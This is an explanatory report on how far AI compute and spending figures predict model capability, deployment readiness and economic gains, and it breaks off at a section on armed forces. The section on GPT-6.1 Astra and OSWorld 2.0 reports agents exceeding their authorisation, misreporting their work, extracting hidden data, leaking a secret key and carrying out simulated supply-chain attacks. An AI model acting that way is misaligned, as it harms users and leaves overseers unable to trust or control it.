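Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, narrowly outscored every model that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had released by the end of August, although the intervals overlap.

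Other measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models have lately been mostly Chinese, though some Chinese models, such as Qwen3.7-Max, are closed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed by about four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months, so the lag depends on the method used to measure it. In cybersecurity, Epoch found a lag of 6–7 months. The true lags may be longer, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known tests.

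### Two readings of the small gap

Compute may matter less than its advocates claim. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a seventh as much as GPT-5 and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. DeepSeek's model scored about the same as GPT-5 and higher than Grok 4. Z.ai's rate of spending on rented research compute in 2025 was about a twentieth of OpenAI's. Its GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, within a point of Muse Spark.

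The other reading is that followers can copy existing models with little compute, while leaders still need large amounts of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with an estimated seventh of the compute, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15-fold a year. This is close to Scher's median of 16-fold for developers catching up with an existing model, and well above the 6-fold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The result fits this reading, but one pair of models with uncertain compute figures isn't enough to confirm it.

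The second reading also explains why no Chinese model appears among the 23 record-setters. If compute hardly mattered, Chinese developers should sometimes have taken the lead, but they have repeatedly only come close. A shortage of chips may be the reason, but so may the American companies' earlier start and greater funding. A Chinese model that took a clear lead with a fraction of the leaders' compute would be strong evidence for the first reading.

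Test scores also don't measure how many customers a company can serve. A company short of chips can serve fewer, however good its model is. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, though prices and national differences in adoption also affect revenue.

Whether developers need large amounts of compute to build the best models matters for export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations expects three million H200 chips to help Chinese developers close the gap with the leading American models. Those chips would mainly let China serve more users if compute matters little to model quality, but they could also help a Chinese developer take the lead if leading requires scale.

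## When is a capable model ready to be deployed?

Extra chips help a developer serve more people only if its system is fit for them to use. Whether those people are prepared to use it is a separate question. The system's own readiness has five parts, and hardware and spending figures are much more relevant to some than to others.

| Part of readiness | The question | What hardware and spending figures reveal |
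|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often does the system finish a task correctly? | Little: more compute tends to raise average scores but gives no failure rate |
| Real tasks | Does it work as well outside the test? | Almost nothing |
| Safety and security | Does it stay within its instructions and resist misuse? | Nothing directly, though a very large training run may justify more testing |
| Cost | Is a finished task worth its price? | Something: chip prices matter, but so does the computation per task |
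| Capacity | How many people or agents can it serve at once? | A great deal |

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability by the length of task a model can handle. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times professionals on most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

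success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its older set of tasks. METR put the 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, in a statement quoted in the discussion thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Those two figures imply that s is about 0.58, so the same curve gives a 90% horizon of just under 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

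METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate. The 7-second figure is therefore only inferred from the curve, but it shows how much the choice of success rate matters. A programmer who can check the result in a minute may accept a system that fails half the time, but a company that wants to process insurance claims without anyone checking them can't use the 50% figure.

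Even the 50% horizon was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted the upper end, which it attributed to a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks and from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The mix of tasks also affects the result. One commenter in the thread noted that Opus 4.5 solved about half of the tasks lasting 4–16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2–4 hours, which were mostly about cybersecurity.

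In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement could therefore move a model that succeeds on about 80% of these tasks from a time horizon of a few minutes to one of nearly half an hour. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also roughly a tenfold increase, but it is much harder.

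Newer models have longer horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026.

A 50% success rate can also mean either that a model succeeds about half the time on each task or that it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. On tasks close to its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. A user who learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those, even though its average success rate is poor.

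### Compounding errors

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds reliable, but a long task may take a hundred steps or more. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If an AI system has a 99% chance of completing each step of a task, and the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of finishing the whole task is about 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps to about 90%.

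The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no error can be undone. Both assumptions are often false. An agent can write faulty code, see it fail, correct it and still complete the task. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons partly to models' greater ability to adapt to their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

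An agent's success rate per step is a poor substitute for testing it on whole tasks, partly because errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of its 100-step tasks but misunderstands the other 10% and gets a tenth of their steps wrong. It gets 99% of all steps right and finishes about 90% of tasks, but it would finish only about 37% if each step had an independent 1% chance of error. Agents can also do worse on long tasks than the per-step rate predicts, because they may forget what they learned early on and make more errors as they continue.

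### Partial and full completion

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whole tasks. It gives AI agents 108 pieces of computer work, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. An average of 27 checkpoints per task determines a score, s, from 0 to 1, and *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, writes the two overall measures in essentially this form:

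partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) / (number of tasks)

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / (number of tasks)

If an agent scores 1, 0.6 and 0.5 on three tasks, its partial score is 70%, but it has fully completed only 33% of the tasks. The table shows results for five of the models, with the cost per completed task calculated from the first and third columns of figures. The first three agents could take several actions at each step.

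| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

The best agent does more than half the work when measured by partial score, but it fully completes only one task in five. Both measures are correct, but they suit different uses. An expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong daily allowance may earn most of the marks, yet the accounts department may still return it. Partial work is useful if a person can quickly see what is missing, but the agents often submitted faulty work without checking it. Finding the error could then take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

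The scores suggest that full completion is not too harsh a measure, because agents usually miss more than one small detail on the tasks they fail. Opus 4.8's completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score of 54.8, which leaves 34.2 points for the other 79.4% of tasks, or an average of about 43% on each. If it had passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently, a 20.6% completion rate would imply a partial score of about 94%. Its actual score is much lower, so its failures must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

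GPT-5.5 earned about 42% on its unfinished tasks, nearly the same as Opus 4.8. The two models differ mostly in how many tasks they finish. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a similar gap for a model with more than a trillion parameters, which completed 21.2% of tasks but had a partial score of 53.3%.

Longer tasks were harder for the agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Short tasks could also be difficult. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents. In one short task, a pop-up window kept moving across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

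### From tests to real work

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. From that score alone, a buyer might have thought AI had largely mastered office software. Even *OSWorld 2.0* is a simulation, with copies of websites and an invented user, so it can't show exactly how well an agent would do in a particular office.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate in the company's own work rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A manager could reasonably give agents the monitoring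 and keep people on the rest.

Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. But METR times contractors who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. That could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four for the difference between tests and real work.

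Part of this difference comes from how evaluators choose tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and it found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

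Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so heavy spending on it can bring rapid gains in mathematics and programming. The same spending may do much less to improve a model's choice of research direction, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

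GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than its predecessor at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. A more persistent agent may finish more tasks, but it may also use an outside service without permission, so greater capability can make a system less ready to deploy.

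*OSWorld 2.0* found similar behaviour in older models. In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. One agent published a project online along with a secret access key. Another noticed that it had 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway. An agent can pass every checkpoint for the requested work and still cause this kind of damage.

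OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release the model in October. An analyst who knew the model's training compute might have correctly predicted that it would be more capable than its predecessor, but couldn't have predicted from that figure that its release would be held back.

The money spent on GPT-6.1 Astra may not be lost. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use the underlying model for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models. By November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on the same base, much of that money went into a later model.

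Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which involve planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation, so the results don't show how often the released product would behave this way. A developer has to judge the model together with its safeguards, because users get both.

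### Technology readiness levels

NASA rates how close a spacecraft technology is to use with technology readiness levels, which run from a basic idea to a system that works in operation. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to machine learning, with ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, and a review at each.

An app that recognises recyclable rubbish, for example, started at level 4 because the team used an existing image-recognition model and an existing tool for producing artificial training images.

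| Level | What it involves | The recycling app |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Idea, small experiments, simulated tests, sound prototype code | Earlier projects had covered most of this |
| 4: Proof of concept | Trying the technology on a real problem with real data | The team checked that the existing parts worked together |
| 5: Capability | Handing over from researchers to a product team | It set requirements for mobile devices and found gaps in the training data |
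| 6: Application | Writing product-quality code and testing it with varied data | It varied the lighting, camera and objects in artificial images and compared them with real ones |
| 7: Integration | Connecting the model to the rest of the product | It designed tests for bias from rare items and wrong labels |
| 8: Flight-ready | Showing that the final system works in expected conditions | It ran the model in the background and tested different mobile devices |
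| 9: Deployment | Monitoring the system in use | It watched for gradual loss of accuracy, which could send the project back to level 4 |

A model can score well on tests while still at an early level on this scale. Lavin and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors find brain cancer in tissue images. It classified the five main types with more than 97% accuracy but was only at level 4. It needed an expert involved and would have required full retraining for a different type of scanner. They also cite a review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19, which found that none of the models were fit for clinical use.

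A system's level is that of its least mature part. If the model is at level 8 but the hospital's data are at level 4, the system is at level 4, and better chips will not raise it. Any change to a deployed component also sends the system back to level 7 or lower. If a supplier replaced a company's AI model every few months, the company would have to repeat its integration tests each time, so rapid progress in models can delay their use.

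The evidence for the framework is limited to case studies by people who developed and used it, with no comparison group of similar projects that didn't use it. The framework also suits a product with one purpose better than a general model. OpenAI's agents might be close to level 9 for monitoring training runs and much lower for writing inference code, so a single level for the model would mean little.

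### Cost and capacity

Even a system that works may be too expensive to deploy. Lavin and colleagues note that Netflix never fully deployed the winning entry in its $1 million contest because the engineering costs were too high. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 cost $351 per completed task, while a person paid $50 an hour would cost about $80 for a task of median length. This comparison understates the agent's cost because it leaves out the expense of finding and correcting its failures.

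Cheaper hardware would lower the cost only slowly. If computing power per dollar kept improving by 30% a year and nothing else changed, the $351 would take more than five years to fall to $80. Better models can lower costs faster, but they can also raise them. Opus 4.8 completed slightly more tasks than Opus 4.7 but cost almost twice as much per completed task.

Hardware figures are most useful for estimating capacity, meaning how much work a deployed system can do:

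tasks per day = tokens produced per second × 86,400 / tokens per task

A data centre that produces 10 million tokens per second could attempt about 23 million *OSWorld 2.0* tasks a day with GPT-5.5, which used about 37,100 tokens per task, or about 3.9 million with Opus 4.8, which used 224,000. After allowing for failures, GPT-5.5 would complete about 3 million a day and Opus 4.8 about 800,000. These estimates assume that a token takes equal computation in both models, which is unlikely. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens per attempt but cost only 2.8 times as much, so the real difference in capacity may be smaller. Even so, a company short of chips might complete more tasks by deploying GPT-5.5, although it fails more often.

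Microsoft's cloud business had a shortage of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Customers were willing to pay for systems that already worked, but Microsoft lacked the capacity to meet all their demand.

Agents make the limit tighter because each user can use so much computation. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, 62% more than in September. If a million people used that much every day, it would cost $876 billion a year, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, and few people would use agents as heavily as its researchers do. But a company that can offer a chatbot to a billion people may be able to offer such an agent to only a small fraction of them.

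A developer may also restrict access for more than one reason. Security concerns and a shortage of compute may both have contributed to the limited release of Mythos. Hardware figures could show whether Anthropic had enough chips to serve everyone, but not whether enough chips would have led it to release the model more widely.

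## How much AI spending turns into results in firms and economies?

A firm that buys a working AI system usually has to change how its people work before it gains much from the system. Economists call the money and time spent on these changes complementary investment. It includes training, data, redesigned work and management, and a new technology yields little without it. Hardware figures leave out nearly all of this investment, which can take much longer than installing the technology.

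### How factories adopted electricity

The best-known example is the electric motor. A steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one huge engine. According to History News Network, owners stacked their factories on many floors around the engine, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed.

*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises the economist Paul David's 1990 account of how factories adopted electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the central drive system. In the 1920s they began to give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. This saved energy and allowed lighter, single-storey buildings.

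Generating stations opened in London and New York in 1881, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and didn't reach half until the 1920s. David's main explanation was that owners couldn't profitably replace working factories built for steam or water power. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories for many different industries.

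Productivity grew faster after the redesign. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it, then more than 5% a year faster from 1919. Someone who used the number of generators in 1900 to judge electricity's economic value would have expected the gains about 20 years too early. AI may spread faster, since a company can start using a coding assistant without a new building, but the company may still have to reorganise its work.

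### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this delay. While a firm reorganises, its staff produce valuable things such as new procedures and skills, but official statistics mostly don't count these as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later, the procedures and skills help the firm produce more, but the statistics don't count them as an input either, so measured productivity rises above its true level.

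Suppose a firm has ten employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It buys an AI tool and has two of them spend two years redesigning the firm's work around it, which loses the firm $400,000 of output. The redesign is worth the same amount, and once finished it adds $80,000 a year to the firm's production.

| Period | Goods produced | Redesign work produced | Measured productivity per employee | True productivity per employee |
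|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2, each | $800,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 onwards, each | $1,080,000 | $0 | $108,000 | $100,000 |

The true figure doesn't change in year 3 because the extra $80,000 is the return on an earlier investment, as it would be if the firm had bought a machine. Ignoring interest, the firm needs five years of higher production to recover what it gave up. An investor who looked only at year 2 would think the AI tool had made the firm 20% less productive.

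For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth from one kind of investment is:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the total value, visible and hidden, per dollar of visible investment, and s is visible investment as a share of output. The growth rates of investment and the capital stock are g_I and g_K. Suppose each visible dollar comes with three hidden ones, so m is 4, and visible investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 60% a year and the capital stock by 30%, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.02 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 1.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 10% while the capital stock grows by 25%, they overstate it by 0.9 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

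Hidden investment can be very large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of a firm's stock market value, although the standard error was about $4. In the 2021 version of their paper, they calculate that counting the hidden investment accompanying computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They found only small effects from AI at that time. To explain the whole slowdown in American economic growth, hidden investment in AI would have had to be roughly 2.7 to 4.1 times the $26–39 billion that companies visibly invested.

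These estimates assume that investors value companies correctly, since the method treats much of a firm's value above its visible assets as hidden investment. In a stock market bubble, it would count overvaluation as skills and procedures. It would also make the four largest spenders' one-day loss of $900 billion in market value look like a huge loss of hidden capital, even though their staff knew as much as the day before. Measured productivity would also fall if a firm had bought a useless tool, so only the later rise can distinguish a J-curve from a bad purchase.

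*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and finds both parts of the curve. Productivity fell after plants introduced AI and rose in the medium term. The plants also had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, so McElheran and colleagues concluded that the early losses were real and "not just mismeasurement". Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, so their growth overstates what a plant could expect when it first adopts AI. The data predate ChatGPT and cover industrial uses, so the delay before gains may differ for language models.

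### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other developers normally review before merging it into the main code.

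The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used the AI tools' logs to date each developer's first use. They then compared the change in each developer's output after that date with the change among other developers at the company whose AI use had stayed the same.

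Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also consider the company's gains an upper bound for the industry, because the company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

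Spending was a poor guide to output at the company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold in that time, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about 12-fold.

The spending may still have been worthwhile, because developers cost far more than the tool. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, the combined cost per pull request of the developer and Claude Code fell from about $580 to $360. That calculation assumes that AI caused the whole increase in pull requests and that the additional ones were as useful as the earlier ones.

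The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features more than doubled. Bug fixes rose even faster, 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo more of their changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the study couldn't rule out slower damage. It also has no data on whether customers got a better product or the company earned more.

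### From writing code to people using it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains at later stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. The table shows output after developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own.

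| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks most between lines of code and files, perhaps partly because AI writes longer code for the same job. The fall from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases matters more, because a release is a finished version that people can use.

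Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which people limit how much of the AI's work a team can finish. In a simplified version with equal weights, output depends on the amount of code, X, and human effort, H:

output = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add barely more. Further gains require more human effort or AI that can also take over the later work. The researchers got the 0.25 by fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so it isn't independent proof that people caused them to shrink.

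They also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, rapidly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four platforms, and a larger share of new apps did not reach even a modest number of users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

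App stores leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may take weeks or months to ship. Some of the missing releases may therefore just be delayed, especially those from autonomous agents, which became widely available in mid-2025.

Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether AI helps developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) gave an early coding assistant to randomly chosen developers at three companies and found that they completed 26% more tasks. In a METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The type of project may explain part of the difference. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in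 older ones.

### How many firms use AI

Adoption surveys are often less informative than they seem, because one experiment with a chatbot can make a firm an AI user. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. In 2021, 22.8% reported any use of AI, but the figure was far lower once the researchers accounted for how intensively plants used it. Plants that already used cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to adopt AI. Having older on-site computer systems wasn't linked to adoption in the same way, so a plant's past spending on computers would have been a poor guide to whether it used AI.

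Software developers have adopted AI much more widely. In a 2026 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers said they used it daily. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) examined code instead of relying on what people report. In *Who is using AI to code?*, they trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company carried a label attributing them to AI. These figures don't measure how much additional useful software people produced.

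### What AI developers' revenue shows

The amount customers pay for AI is the strongest evidence that it is already useful. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year.

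Capital expenditure is based on what a company expects customers to want, so it can include chips that sit in a warehouse and earn nothing. Revenue shows what customers have agreed to pay for. Because they can stop paying for a tool they find useless, continued revenue is better evidence of use than a survey or a launch announcement. The $105 billion is about a seventh of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, although their investments also serve other businesses and should last several years.

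But revenue from AI is a cost to the companies that buy it. When the software company increased its spending on Claude Code 20-fold, Anthropic's revenue from that customer rose by the same factor, yet the customer's developers completed only 1.7 times as many pull requests. Revenue can therefore grow much faster than customers' output. This also helps explain how AI companies' revenue could grow so quickly without an increase in app use. Many customers may be paying for internal software that doesn't appear in app stores, or paying now for benefits they expect later.

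Revenue can also mislead in other ways:

- **Subsidised use.** Suppose a developer charges $20 for a service that costs it $50 to provide. Its revenue proves that customers value the service at $20 or more, but doesn't show that they would pay the full cost. Investors were expected to cover more than half of Anthropic's costs in 2025.
- **Trials.** If a bank spends $1 million in one month on a pilot project, annualising that month's revenue turns it into $12 million, even if the bank then cancels.
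- **Sales between AI companies.** If a start-up collects $100 from a customer and pays $80 of it to Anthropic for the underlying model, adding the two companies' revenues gives $180. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026, after the removal of such double counting.
- **Accounting.** When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If that share were $40 of every $100, identical sales would make Anthropic look two and a half times as large.

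Revenue can understate use as well, because it misses free chatbots and models that companies download and run themselves.

How long the growth will last depends partly on its cause. You and Bye distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (existing models reaching more users). Growth from diffusion slows as the market fills up, but each major improvement in the models may open a new market. They suggest that coding agents improved enough to open one around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which would make the 2026 surge partly a one-off. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that these dates and figures are too uncertain to take literally.

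Even so, generative AI's revenue is only around a thousandth of the world economy. If OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. Although You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast, they use it to show that within six years either the growth must slow or AI must have transformed the economy.

### Invention and diffusion in countries

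The same gap between having a technology and using it can appear in whole countries. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that analysts pay too much attention to which country invents a technology first. He argued that long-term growth depends more on diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread new technologies through its economy. He also cited an estimate that 93% of rich countries' productivity gains come from knowledge developed abroad.

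His historical example is the Soviet Union, which he describes in more detail in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit*. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national income on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. A comparison of countries across nine technologies ranked it best at pioneering them and worst at adopting them throughout the economy. American officials who relied on research spending and PhD counts greatly overestimated its technological strength.

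Ding argued that China had a similar weakness. He divided the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that reflect invention and those that reflect diffusion, then averaged each country's world rankings.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank for invention | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank for diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology (2017) | 83 | 16 |
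| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |

He also reported that over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than twice the share of Chinese firms. Cloud computing lets a firm use AI without buying its own chips.

The measures all support the same conclusion, but some are weak. The average ranks depend on how Ding sorted the indicators, and a rank doesn't show how far apart two countries are. Counting universities with published AI researchers arguably measures invention as much as diffusion, since a university can train good engineers without publishing research. The data also come from 2017 to 2021, before companies had adopted modern chatbots and coding agents.

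Events since then have weakened parts of his case. In 2023 Ding said that China was "years, not months" behind in language models, but by 2026 its leading models trailed by only about four to nine months. He also saw the cost of using large models as an obstacle for small and medium-sized Chinese businesses. Many of the best freely downloadable models are now Chinese, so these businesses can get a capable model without paying a developer, although they still need hardware to run it. Daniotti and colleagues found that the American lead over other countries in AI-written code was modest and shrinking. Chinese firms may therefore be adopting AI faster than Ding expected, but this evidence doesn't directly measure how many use it or what they gain.

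The low revenue of Chinese AI companies fits Ding's view that Chinese businesses are slow to adopt new technology, but lower prices and free models could also explain it.

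## What do armed forces need besides the hardware?

Analysts counted weapons long before anyone counted AI chips, and their counts could be badly misleading. In one of the best-known cases, the French army had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940 but collapsed in six weeks.

### France and Germany in 1940

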